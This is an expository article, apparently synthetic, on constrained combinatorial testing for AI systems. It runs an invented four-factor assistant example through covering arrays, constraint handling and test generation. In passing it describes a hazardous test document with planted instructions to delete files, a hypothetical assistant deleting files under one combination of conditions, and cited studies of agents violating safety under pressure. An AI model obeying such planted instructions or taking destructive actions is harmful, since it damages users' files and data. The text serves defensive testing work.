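# Searching for harmful feature interactions in AI models under input constraints

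## Harmful combinations and how tests describe them

Combinatorial testing is a way to test systems whose behaviour depends on many conditions. The tester lists the conditions, gives each a few possible values, and picks a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different conditions (or every triple, which takes more tests) occurs together at least once. Software engineers developed the method from the 1980s on to catch failures that occur only when two or more conditions combine. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where the same kind of failure occurs.

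Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show the simplest case with a short program that reaches a faulty line only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A test with low pressure and a small volume passes, and so does a test with high pressure and a large volume. The two tests cover both low pressure and large volume, but they miss the bug because neither combines the two. Kuhn and colleagues call this an interaction failure. It can go unnoticed in a product for months, until a new customer has an unusual combination of account values.

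Trained models fail this way too, although nobody can trace the failure to a faulty line of code. For example, a photograph of two household cleaners is harmless, and so is the question "Can I mix these for a better result?", but answering yes to the two together could put someone in hospital. *SIUO*, one of the benchmarks used in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), consists of cases like this, where the text and image are each safe but their joint meaning can lead a model to give an unsafe answer. Combinations of images can have the same effect. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) assembles 1,434 unsafe cases from individually benign images and matches them with as many safe cases, to check that a model doesn't also treat harmless sets of images as dangerous.

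With agents (language models that can act through tools such as a file system or an email account), the conditions for harm lie partly outside the input. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when the models worked as plain chatbots. Violations appeared in stress tests that combined ambiguity, pressure to get a useful result, and authority to carry out actions. Those scenarios were deliberately harsh, so the violation rates are higher than in routine use. Everyday users rarely meet all three conditions at once, and the paper notes that they may therefore come to trust such a system too much.

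### An assistant with four factors

This section illustrates its terms with an invented assistant, a language model that reads a document and does something with it. A test of this assistant can vary four things.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Task | summarise, write code, send a message |
| Environment | isolated, live |
| Tools | simulated, read-only, read-write |
| Document | plain, long, foreign-language, hazardous test document |

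The isolated environment is a copy with no link to anyone's real files or accounts. Simulated tools return made-up results without changing anything. The hazardous test document contains material that testers would keep away from a working system, such as planted instructions to delete files.

A *factor* is a condition that a test can vary, and a *level* is one of its values. A *test* has one level for every factor, for instance "summarise, live, read-only, long". A *combination* specifies levels for only some of the factors, so "read-write tools with a foreign-language document" is a combination of two factors, or a 2-way combination. If a tester designs a test suite to cover all combinations of *t* factors, the suite's *strength* is *t*.

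Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 tests, but two constraints rule some out. Simulated tools cannot be used in the live environment, and the hazardous document should be used only in the isolated environment with simulated tools. Each of the three ordinary documents can be used with five pairings of environment and tools, which makes 15 combinations. The hazardous document adds one more. Combining these 16 with the three tasks leaves 48 valid tests.

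The four factors yield 53 pairs of levels, of which 49 are valid. The other four can never occur in a valid test: live with simulated tools, live with the hazardous document, and the hazardous document with either read-only or read-write tools. The second rule excludes the hazardous document with read-write tools even though its wording does not include read-write tools.

Now suppose the assistant deletes a file whenever it has read-write tools and a foreign-language document. Six valid tests contain that pair, one for each task in each environment, and all six fail. The other twelve valid tests with read-write tools pass, and so do the other nine with a foreign-language document. Anyone who tested one factor at a time, with the rest at harmless settings, would judge both levels safe.

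This example is adapted from Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021), who study test suites that can identify a fault. They use a shopping app with the same numbers of levels and the same two rules. In the app, the environment is a shipping address, the tools are a delivery method, and the hazardous document is a gift card, which works only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. Only the names differ, so Jin and colleagues' proofs and counts for the shopping app also hold for the assistant.

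### Six tests in place of 1,024

Forty-eight tests are manageable, but each added factor multiplies the number. Ten on/off factors require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, gives the example of a panel of 34 switches, which has about 17 billion settings. Testing them all at one per second would take more than five centuries.

Pairs are far less numerous than tests. Ten on-off factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has four settings (on-on, on-off, off-on, off-off), which makes 180 two-way combinations. Any single test contains 45 of them at once. It should therefore be possible to pack all 180 into a few tests, and Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe a standard construction that needs only six. With the factors labelled A to J and 1 standing for "on", it gives:

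| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first test switches every factor on. Each factor is also on in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two factors share the same pair of tests. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so the design has room for ten factors.

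These tests cover all four on-off combinations of any two factors. Both factors are on in test 1. They are on in different pairs of the five tests below it, so each is on in some test where the other is off. The two pairs include at most four of those five tests, so both factors are off in at least one.

A *covering array* of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination appears at least once. The array above has strength 2 and is as small as possible. For on-off factors and strength 2, *N* tests can handle at most C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors, where C is the binomial coefficient and the brackets mean rounding up. Five tests can handle four factors, six can handle ten, and eight can handle 35, so eight tests would cover every pair of switches on Kuhn's panel.

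Higher strength requires more tests. Kuhn and colleagues cover all triples of ten on-off factors in 13 tests. For the 34-switch panel, Kuhn needs 33 tests to cover all triples and 85 to cover all combinations of four switches. In general, the number of tests at strength *t* grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, for *n* factors with *v* levels each, so it rises much faster with added levels or higher strength than with added factors.

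If a failure depends on at most *t* factors, some test in a covering array of strength *t* will contain the combination that triggers it. The case for using a small *t* rests on the empirical claim that most software faults involve few factors. The array is not guaranteed to cover larger combinations. The array above has six tests on ten factors, which contain at most 6 × 120 = 720 of the 960 possible 3-way combinations, so at least a quarter of them go untested. When a test fails, the result also doesn't identify the cause, since any of the test's 45 pairs might be responsible.

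A test also needs an *oracle*, the rule or judge that decides whether it has failed. Kuhn and colleagues regard this as the most glaring difficulty in testing, because well-chosen inputs are of little help if nobody can tell what the right outputs are. The simplest oracle only checks for crashes. Others check conditions written into the code, or compare the result with a mathematical model of what the program should do. For the assistant, a short script can compare the files before and after a run to see whether any are missing. It is harder to decide whether a summary misleads its reader, and a person or another model has to make that judgment. A different oracle may therefore produce a different list of harmful combinations, even when the system and the tests stay the same.

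### Three meanings of "feature"

Papers on machine learning often speak of features where software testers speak of factors or parameters, and the word covers three quite different things.

"Feature" can mean a property of the input, such as the document's length or language in the running example. Choosing these properties is a separate step, which Kuhn illustrates with a find-and-replace function. The function has only two inputs, the search text and its replacement, but the tester can vary properties such as the string's length, blanks and quotation marks. Seven of these properties give 2,592 possible tests, and 19 are enough to cover every pair of values. Kuhn's example of a real bug in such a function is a memory overflow that occurred only when the search string and its replacement were each one character long, whichever characters they were.

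A feature can also be a setting of the deployed system, such as the browser and database that a program runs on, or the assistant's environment and tool permissions. These settings matter a good deal for agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into twelve failure modes and finds that the deployment configuration, rather than the model alone, determines what users can see, stop and undo when something goes wrong. All twelve modes occurred at both levels of autonomy in the study, though the failures differed in form and reach. A tester who varies only the prompts does not test how changes to these settings affect the system.

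The word can also refer to a variable inside the model, such as the activity of one neuron or a *latent variable*, a coordinate in the compressed description of inputs that a generative model has learned. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses the dimensions of a model's input and output spaces as its factors, and mentions earlier work that applied the method to hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) likewise treats the feature space used to train and test a model as the system's parameters. These quantities are often continuous, so the tester must first divide them into a finite set of levels. Where to place the boundaries is a matter of judgement, and it can affect what counts as covered.

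The three kinds also differ in how much control the tester has. The tester can simply pick a foreign-language document or switch off a permission. But a neuron's activity depends on the input, so to cover "neuron 12 high, neuron 40 low" the tester must find an input that produces that combination, and such an input may not exist.

### Triggers and statistical interactions

The idea of varying many conditions together is older than software. According to *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012), Ronald Fisher and his contemporaries developed the design of experiments in the 1920s, largely to improve farm yields, and others applied it to clinical trials and manufacturing. In the 1980s the engineer Genichi Taguchi inspired software testers to borrow the orthogonal array from this field, a design in which every pair of levels occurs equally often.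 Robert Mandl published an early application, to compiler testing, in 1985. Two years later Keizo Tatsumi observed that each combination needs to occur only once and that a test suite must leave out invalid combinations, which led software testing away from the design of experiments. No orthogonal array matches four factors with two levels and one with three, for example, so testers had to adapt one with eight tests, while a covering array, which doesn't require equal frequency, needs only six. Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows explained the link between covering arrays and software testing in 1998.

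Classical experimentation and software testing have come to mean different things by "interaction". According to Kuhn, a classical experiment measures a quantity, which an interaction usually raises or lowers, while a software test passes or fails, and an interaction changes the path the program takes. Jin and colleagues turn the software meaning into a strict rule that a test fails if and only if it contains at least one faulty combination.

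A statistical interaction occurs when the joint effect of conditions differs from what their separate effects predict. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* stresses that this prediction depends on whether effects are assumed to add or to multiply, and that an interaction on either scale need not have a meaningful causal interpretation. In an invented example, an assistant leaks a private address in 2 per cent of runs under ordinary conditions, 4 per cent with a foreign-language document, and 6 per cent with read-write tools. If the increases add, both conditions together should give 8 per cent. If the risks multiply (one condition doubles the risk and the other triples it), they should give 12 per cent. If the tester observes 12 per cent, there is an interaction on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative scale, although the leak rate is the same.

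Medical statistics has a concept closer to the faulty line of code. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* describes a "sufficient cause interaction", in which at least one patient would survive with both treatments but not with either one alone. This is a claim about mechanism, and inferring it from group averages requires further assumptions, including that neither treatment ever harms anyone.

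A triggering combination and a statistical interaction can each occur without the other. If read-write tools alone made the assistant fail every time, every test that pairs them with a foreign-language document would fail too, but the document would have contributed nothing, so the faulty combination has strength 1. Two conditions can also interact without causing harm. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests guard models, which screen requests for danger, on 428 image-text pairs that are benign as a whole, although one part may look unsafe by itself, such as a scene that turns out to be fiction. A guard model fails on these pairs when it flags them as unsafe.

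For AI systems, a *harmful combination* should be defined as a combination of features that makes the system fail, or makes it fail more often than expected from the individual features. The definition needs to include failure rates because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A combination that causes a leak in 12 per cent of runs has an 88 per cent chance of passing a single test.

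## Why some combinations cannot be tested

The assistant's two rules remove 24 of its 72 tests. Both are written as the same kind of formula, but they have very different implications for safety. One rule excludes simulated tools on the live system. Like the excluded gift card combination in the shopping app, this cannot happen in use, because the live system has no simulated tools installed. The other rule excludes a hazardous document with read-write tools. The testers have agreed not to try that combination, but anyone who can email the assistant a document can create it.

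### Four reasons to leave a combination out

Some combinations are logically or physically impossible. A character can't be superscript and subscript at once, and a program can't run on an operating system it hasn't been built for. Such combinations pose no risk and need no test, as long as they really are impossible and stay that way. *Repairing Over-Constrained Models for Combinatorial Robustness Testing* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) gives the Edge browser on Linux as an impossible configuration. Microsoft has since released Edge for Linux, so a test suite that still excluded this combination would miss a configuration people now use.

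In other cases the system is supposed to reject the combination. Fögen and Lichter's main example is a customer registration service that should return an error message when the title is "Mrs" and the given name is "John". Customers will enter this combination anyway, and a faulty program might accept it, so tests need to check that the message appears. Fögen and Lichter therefore distinguish *exclusion-constraints*, which describe combinations that no test should contain, from *error-constraints*, which describe combinations that ordinary tests should avoid but extra tests should include one at a time, because the program stops at the first invalid entry without checking the rest. The extra tests are worthwhile because error-handling code can contain up to three times as many faults as normal code, according to earlier work that they cite.

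Other tests could run but would endanger someone, break the law or cost too much. The hazardous document is in this category. Leaving these tests out protects people during testing but not afterwards, so the team should record each omitted combination as untested. Sometimes a milder version is possible. If the team trusts its isolation, it could let the assistant use read-write tools on the copied files, which would add three tests with the hazardous document, one for each task. The live runs would still be excluded.

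Finally, testers leave out combinations that they consider pointless. In *Combinatorial Interaction Testing for Automated Constraint Repair*, Gargantini, Petke and Radavelli give the example of the file-search program `find`, which testers don't need to run with every possible search string on an empty file. Such judgements are usually sound, but each is an untested prediction that nothing will go wrong.

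### Hard and soft constraints

*A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of constraint. A *hard* constraint excludes combinations that would prevent a test from running. A *soft* constraint excludes combinations that testers see no need to test, based on their knowledge and experience, though a suite can include a few of them without harm. Renée Bryce and Charles Colbourn implemented soft constraints by giving undesirable combinations negative weights. Their algorithm avoided those combinations where it could and put the ones it could not avoid in the last tests of the suite. Undesirable combinations still occurred about 3 per cent of the time.

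A constraint that excludes dangerous combinations is neither hard nor soft by these definitions, because the tests would run and their results would be informative. Testers still have to treat it as hard when they generate a suite, since even one violation could, for example, delete real files. They also have to report the excluded combinations as a gap in coverage.

### Writing the rules down

A constraint is a condition that is true or false of each test. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (Jin and Tsuchiya, 2018) combines all the constraints into one function φ. A test σ is valid if φ(σ) is true, and a combination is valid if at least one valid test contains it. The paper's example is a mobile phone with five factors, 108 possible tests and seven constraints, such as "a graphical email viewer requires a colour display". Only 31 of the 108 tests satisfy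 all seven.

Nobody wants to write out φ test by test. Wu and colleagues describe several shorter forms, of which these are the commonest:

| Form | Example | Forbidden combinations it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden combination | Not live with simulated tools | That pair |
| Implication | Hazardous document ⇒ simulated tools | Hazardous document with read-only tools; hazardous document with read-write tools |
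| Numeric rule | Three factors with values 0, 1 or 2 must add up to at least 3 | Ten triples, from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) |
| Shielding | The recipient matters only when the task is to send a message | None until the factor has an extra level |

Forbidden combinations and implications are interchangeable. Forbidding "live" with "simulated tools" is the same as requiring "live ⇒ no simulated tools" or "simulated tools ⇒ isolated". A numeric rule can replace many forbidden combinations. For example, the rule that at least five of ten machines must run Windows rather than Linux takes one line and replaces 210 forbidden combinations, each with six Linux machines.

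Shielding concerns factors that sometimes don't apply. Suppose the testers add a fifth factor, the message's recipient, with the levels "inside" and "outside" the organisation. This factor has no meaning when the task is to summarise, yet every test must have a level for every factor. The usual remedy is to add a level "none", which is required when the task isn't to send a message and forbidden when it is.

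Constraints are easy to write down incorrectly. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains constraints with a system that has 36 possible tests. Its written rule is that a VPN (a private network connection) works only on the browser IE under Linux, but its formula forbids IE under Linux from using the ordinary local network. The formula excludes two tests, leaving the 34 that the paper reports, but it permits a VPN with Firefox on Windows. If the written rule means that a VPN needs both IE and Linux, only 20 tests are valid, and four of the nine tests in the paper's covering array break the rule.

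Two rules that permit the same tests can permit different ones once new options are added. "The hazardous document requires simulated tools" and "the hazardous document must not go with read-only or read-write tools" both leave the same 48 tests for the assistant. If the developers then add append-only tools, the second rule would allow the hazardous document to be combined with them, while the first would still forbid it. Wu and colleagues report that Rachel Tzoref-Brill and Shahar Maoz identified this problem in test models that change over time. It is a good reason to write safety rules that name what is allowed.

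### Constraints that nobody wrote

The assistant needs only two short rules:

- live ⇒ the tools are not simulated
- hazardous document ⇒ the tools are simulated

No valid test can combine the hazardous document with the live environment, because the document requires simulated tools and the live environment excludes them. Neither rule explicitly forbids the pair, but no level for the tools satisfies both rules. Wu and colleagues call this an *implicit constraint*. The earlier wording, which required both simulated tools and the isolated environment for the hazardous document, therefore didn't need to include the environment.

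An implicit constraint can arise when every level of some factor appears in a forbidden combination. Simulated tools cannot be combined with the live environment, and neither read-only nor read-write tools can be combined with the hazardous document. Those are the only three tool levels, so the remaining parts of the forbidden pairs, the live environment and the hazardous document, cannot be combined either. Serra and colleagues give the same derivation for on/off factors: if A cannot be on while B is off, and B cannot be on while C is off, then A cannot be on while C is off. Here A is the hazardous document, B is simulated tools and C is isolation.

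Longer chains of constraints are harder to spot. In Jin and Tsuchiya's phone example, the 2-megapixel camera doesn't work with the black-and-white display or the 8-million-colour display, so it needs the 16-million-colour one. The camera also doesn't work with the graphical email viewer, and a phone with both the camera and the 16-million-colour display can't have the text email viewer. A phone with this camera therefore can't have any email viewer, though no single rule forbids combining the camera with the text viewer.

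To decide whether a combination is valid, testers have to check whether some choice of values for the remaining factors satisfies every rule at once. They can't just look the combination up in the list of rules. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) identifies this check as the difficult part of constraint handling. In practice, a constraint-solving program performs it.

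### Missing rules and excessive rules

A missing constraint lets invalid tests into the suite. Suppose nobody recorded that the live system has no simulated tools. A test might then require the assistant to send a message with a simulated mail tool. No message goes out, and the script that checks for one records a failure, although the assistant did nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that such results can be hard to distinguish from real failures. If the test doesn't run at all, it also masks the valid combinations in it, leaving them untested.

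An excessive constraint is worse because the test results do not reveal it. Suppose the assistant deletes files when it has read-write tools and a foreign-language document, but a tester forbids that pair because nobody in the office edits such documents. The rule removes all six failing tests, and the other 42 pass. Coverage counts only valid pairs, so if the suite covers the remaining 48, the test report shows 100 per cent coverage and no failures.

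Researchers have studied how to satisfy constraints much more than how to get the constraints right. Of the 129 papers from 1987 to 2018 in Wu and colleagues' survey, 106 are about generating tests that satisfy given constraints, and only a few are about finding or maintaining the constraints. Only 32 per cent of test-generation studies up to 2018 handled constraints at all, and the share was 30 per cent in the last four years of that period. These figures are now dated. *Combinatorial Testing Approaches* (Fadhil, Abdullah and Younis, 2022) includes support for constraints among its criteria for comparing 97 publications. But Serra and colleagues found in 2026 that people still often generate tests as if no combinations were forbidden and then patch the result.

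Most testers write constraints by hand, from documentation and experience. Wu and colleagues describe some early attempts to infer them automatically. Hiroyuki Nakagawa and Tatsuhiro Tsuchiya looked for values that appear close together in requirements documents. They also counted web search results for pairs of values and excluded pairs with extremely few hits. Both methods handle only pairs, and the experiments were preliminary. The search-engine method can also exclude pairs that are rare but possible, and harms in rare combinations can easily go unnoticed without testing.

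Once the rules are written, testers can use software to check whether the rules contradict each other, whether any are redundant, and whether they make any level impossible. Testers can also review the combinations of two or three factors at a time to see whether the valid ones are those they expected. Implicit constraints deserve special attention in this review because nobody chose them.

Gargantini and colleagues use the system's behaviour to correct the rules. For each test, they check whether the rules permit it and whether the system accepts it. When the two disagree, a fault-finding tool narrows the disagreement down to a combination, and their method adds a rule against that combination or an exception for it. They tried the method on five sets of rules from the literature after planting errors in them, for instance by deleting a rule or changing an "and" to an "or". It repaired 37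 per cent of the disagreements on average. It repaired 49 per cent when it started from valid and invalid tests together, but only 10 to 21 per cent, depending on the system, when it started from valid tests alone. This difference is expected, because tests that obey the rules can reveal a missing rule but never an excessive one.

Gargantini and colleagues also applied the method to Django, a framework for building websites, with 24 of its settings as factors. A configuration counted as accepted if the home page loaded. They began with no rules, partly because they thought Django would accept every configuration, but the empty rule set was wrong on 79 per cent of the tests. About an hour of automatic inference reduced this to 8 per cent. Three rules they had written by hand were wrong on 3 per cent, and the method then found a fourth rule that removed the remaining errors. This doesn't prove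 the four rules correct, since the researchers could only check them against the tests they had generated.

This kind of repair works for rules about what a system accepts, but it would do harm if applied to a safety rule. The assistant accepts a hazardous document with read-write tools, so the method would classify the rule against that pair as excessive and write an exception. It would also have to run the forbidden test to reach that result. Testers should keep such prohibitions on a separate list that no repair tool can edit.

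### Where a neural model's valid inputs end

AI models reject few inputs. An image classifier returns a label for any grid of pixels of the right size, including pure noise, and a language model responds to almost any string of text. Django, by contrast, fails to load when its settings clash. Testers therefore can't tell from a model's output which inputs are sensible, and often nobody has written that down either. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), the testers of an object detector had to devise their own rudimentary scheme of inputs, with the classes person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats the choice of input parameters and values as the key to whether combinatorial testing works on such systems.

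The boundary between valid and invalid combinations is also often a matter of degree. Suppose the factors for testing a pedestrian detector include fog and distance, with "dense fog" and "far away" among their levels. A distant pedestrian is faintly visible in the thinnest fog that counts as dense, but the image is plain grey in the thickest, so the combination is valid for some images and invalid for others. A rule that excludes the combination discards the hardest images that the detector could still be expected to get right. Without the rule, the test suite may count the detector as failing when it finds nobody in a plain grey image. Using finer levels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

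The best justification for excluding a combination is a physical or logical argument that it cannot occur. For example, a camera fixed indoors never films falling snow. If someone has tested it, an enforced barrier is also enough, such as a permission check that withholds write access whenever a document comes from outside. An instruction to users is much weaker, because users can ignore it.

The absence of a combination from records of past use is weak evidence that it will not occur. A combination that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 requests has about a one in twenty chance of being missing from 10,000 independent records. A service with a million requests a day would receive that combination about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that future use resembles past use, which is false when an attacker searches for unusual inputs. Some researchers train a generative model to recognise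 realistic inputs, but the result depends on which inputs happened to be in its training data.

If several people can't tell whether an image like the grey rectangle shows a pedestrian, the tester has no oracle and may reasonably leave the image out of the score. The car will still have to drive through the fog, so the tester needs to check something else for that case, such as whether the car slows down when fog blocks its camera's view.

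## Building a small test suite that respects the constraints

Once the rules are settled, the tester needs a small set of valid tests that covers every combination the rules allow. Jin and colleagues define such a set formally. For a set of tests *A* and a combination *T*, let ρ(*T*) be the tests in *A* that contain *T*. Then *A* is a *constrained covering array* of strength *t* if every test in *A* satisfies the constraints and ρ(*T*) is non-empty for every valid *t*-way combination *T*.

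An array of strength *t* also covers all smaller valid combinations, because each one is part of some valid test and therefore part of some valid *t*-way combination, which the array must contain.

### Deleting invalid tests leaves gaps

An obvious shortcut is to generate an ordinary covering array and delete whatever breaks a rule. Jin and colleagues print a 13-test array for the shopping app that ignores its rules. Translated to the assistant, four of the 13 tests are invalid, and deleting them loses six valid pairs:

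| Deleted test | Valid pairs lost with it |
|---|---|
| Summarise, live, simulated, hazardous | Summarise with hazardous |
| Write code, isolated, read-write, hazardous | Write code with read-write; write code with hazardous |
| Write code, live, simulated, foreign-language | Foreign-language with write code, with live, and with simulated |
| Send a message, live, read-only, hazardous | None |

The nine remaining tests obey the rules but cover only 43 of the 49 valid pairs. For example, no test gives the assistant a foreign-language document in the live environment, although no rule forbids it. The test results won't show this gap, so the team will miss it unless they recount the pairs.

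Filling the gap takes four more tests. The hazardous document needs one test with "summarise" and another with "write code". The foreign-language document needs one test with simulated tools and another in the live environment, since those two levels can't go together. The repaired suite has 13 tests again, one more than necessary. Jin and colleagues' constrained array has 12:

| Test | Task | Environment | Tools | Document |
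|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summarise | isolated | simulated | plain |
| 2 | summarise | isolated | simulated | hazardous |
| 3 | summarise | live | read-only | long |
| 4 | summarise | live | read-write | foreign-language |
| 5 | write code | isolated | simulated | foreign-language |
| 6 | write code | isolated | simulated | hazardous |
| 7 | write code | isolated | read-write | long |
| 8 | write code | live | read-only | plain |
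| 9 | send a message | isolated | simulated | long |
| 10 | send a message | isolated | simulated | hazardous |
| 11 | send a message | isolated | read-only | foreign-language |
| 12 | send a message | live | read-write | plain |

These tests cover all 49 valid pairs. No smaller suite can, because the three tasks and four documents form 12 valid pairs and each test contains only one of them. For any system, a suite that covers all valid pairs needs at least as many tests as there are valid pairs between any two factors. At strength 3, the task, tools and document have 30 valid triples, so covering all valid triples takes at least 30 of the 48 valid tests.

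### Building one test at a time

Most tools don't look for the smallest possible suite. They build a fairly small one quickly by making whichever choice covers the most new pairs at each step, which computer scientists call a *greedy* method. David Cohen, Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues described an influential version, AETG, in 1997. It builds each test as follows:

1. Choose the level that occurs in the most uncovered pairs. For the assistant, this is at first the isolated environment, which has ten valid pairs.
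2. Put the other factors in random order.
3. Give each factor in turn the level that forms the most uncovered pairs with the levels already chosen.
4. Repeat the first three steps to make several candidates, typically 50, and keep the one that covers the most new pairs.

AETG adds tests in this way until no pairs remain to be covered. PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, also builds its suite one test at a time, but it starts each test from a combination that is still uncovered and builds only one candidate. By default, it produces the same suite every time it is given the same input.

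Constraints complicate the third step. Suppose the algorithm has chosen the live environment and is about to add the hazardous document. The assistant's rules exclude that pair only implicitly, so comparing it with the list wouldn't rule it out, and the algorithm would then find no valid choice of tools. Before each choice, the algorithm therefore has to check that the unfinished test can still be completed without breaking a rule.

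One way to check is to call a constraint solver each time. Another is to work out all the implicit constraints in advance, as *Avocado* (Richter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) does for an open-source testing framework. In the paper's example, the rules forbid black squares, black triangles and black circles. Those are the only shapes, so nothing can be black. The program adds the rule "never black" and drops the three rules it makes redundant. A new rule can lead to further ones, so the program repeats both steps until the list stops changing. The finished list contains only *minimal forbidden combinations*, which are forbidden whatever values the other factors take and contain no smaller forbidden combination.

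This list makes it simple to check a test, which is valid if it contains none of the forbidden combinations. In the example, the program marks 13 of the 78 pairs as invalid, leaving 65 to cover. But the list can become very long when many rules interact, whereas a solver can work from the original rules.

Avocado then generates two random valid tests at a time and keeps the one that differs more from the tests it already has. When new random tests mostly repeat pairs already covered, it switches to choosing uncovered pairs that fit together in one test. It uses any remaining time to look for a smaller suite.

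Greedy methods become less efficient towards the end of a suite. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran PICT and a similar tool called Jenny on 100 randomly generated systems, and covering the last 10 per cent of pairs took about 40 per cent of the tests. The leftover pairs often need different levels of the same factor, so they can't share a test. A team that can't run the whole suite can still cover about 90 per cent of the pairs with the first 60 per cent of the tests.

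### Adding one factor at a time

IPOG, which Yu Lei and colleagues published in 2007, builds all the tests together, one factor at a time, instead of finishing one test before starting the next. The version for pairs begins with one test for each valid pair of levels of the first two factors. It then gives each test a level of the third factor, again choosing the level that covers the most new pairs. If some pairs remain uncovered, it adds new tests for them before moving to the fourth factor.

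For the assistant, IPOG could start with the 12 pairs of task and document as unfinished tests, then add tools to each. The three tests with the hazardous document must have simulated tools, but the other nine have no such restriction. Suppose IPOG goes through the tasks in the order of the table above, with the documents in the order plain, long, foreign-language, hazardous. It gives the three "summarise" tests without the hazardous document simulated, read-only and read-write tools, respectively. The "write code" test with the plain document gets read-only tools.

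The next test combines "write code" with the long document. Adding either simulated or read-write tools would cover two new pairs, so the algorithm has to break a tie. If it chooses read-write, the remaining tests can cover every other pair, but if it chooses simulated, at least one pair will be left over and the suite will need a thirteenth test. A greedy algorithm doesn't look far enough ahead to detect this difference.

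After the better choice, adding the environment requires no new tests. The six tests with simulated tools must be isolated, and the other six can cover all the pairs that involve the live environment. With suitable tie-breaks, the result is exactly Jin and colleagues' 12-test array.

### Searching for the smallest suite

Unlike greedy methods, exact methods can show that a suite is as small as possible. They fix the number of tests *N* and determine whether a suite of that size exists. To do this, a program creates a yes-or-no variable for every combination of test, factor and level, such as "test 3 uses read-only tools". It then requires each test to have exactly one level per factor and obey the rules, and each valid pair to occur in at least one test.

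A *satisfiability solver* either finds values that meet all these conditions or proves that none exist. If it finds a suite, the tester lowers *N* by one and tries again. The last size that works is the minimum. *Integer programming* solves the same problem with inequalities. If *x* is 1 when a test uses the live environment and *y* is 1 when it uses simulated tools, the rule against combining them becomes *x* + *y* ≤ 1. In general, a test may include at most *p* − 1 levels of a forbidden combination of *p* levels.

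These methods become slow as systems grow, partly because the order of the tests doesn't affect coverage. The 12-test array can be written in about 479 million orders, so a solver may spend a lot of time ruling out reorderings of the same failed attempt.

### Why forbidden pairs make the problem hard

For on/off factors without constraints, the formula given earlier shows that *N* tests can cover at most C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors pairwise, so finding the smallest suite doesn't require a solver.

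Serra and colleagues explain the formula through the columns of the array, each of which lists one factor's values across the tests. When *N* is even, the tester can use any columns in which the factor is on in exactly half the tests, provided no two columns are identical or exact opposites. Any two such columns include all four combinations of on and off. If they never had the first factor on and the second off, the second would be on wherever the first was, and since each is on equally often, the columns would be identical. Similar arguments cover the other three combinations. With six tests, there are 20 columns with three ons, which form ten pairs of opposites. The tester can use one column from each pair, so six tests can handle ten factors.

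This scheme doesn't work when a pair of settings is forbidden. If factor C can be on only when E is on, E must be on in every test that has C on, and in at least one more to cover "C off, E on". The two factors can no longer each be on in exactly half the tests, so the tester can't take the next column from a list. With many such rules, choosing one column limits the choices for others.

Elizabeth Maltais and Lucia Moura proved in 2010 that finding the smallest pairwise suite is *NP-hard* when pairs can be forbidden. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With on/off factors and forbidden pairs, the hard part is keeping the suite small. A program can quickly check whether a pair is valid and complete it to a valid test, so it can easily produce a suite with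 one test per valid pair. With three or more levels per factor, even finding a single valid test can be NP-hard.

More constraints don't always mean more tests. Serra and colleagues give an example with five on/off factors, which need six tests if there are no constraints. Forbidding "D on, E off" leaves the minimum at six. Forbidding "C on, E off" as well reduces it to five:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
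|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second rule helps because the suite no longer has to include a test with C on and E off. A third rule, against "B on, E off", raises the minimum to six again. It would force E on in test 3 of the table, leaving no test with both A and E off. So if a rule change shrinks the suite, the remaining pairs may happen to fit together better, or there may be fewer of them to cover.

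### How close fast methods come to the minimum

Serra and colleagues tested their methods on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on/off factors and between 1 and 80 forbidden pairs. Each method had 30 minutes per problem, except ACTS, NIST's test generator, which ran to completion. They compared exact integer programming with a faster method of their own, which first decides roughly how often each factor should be on and then searches for columns that fit.

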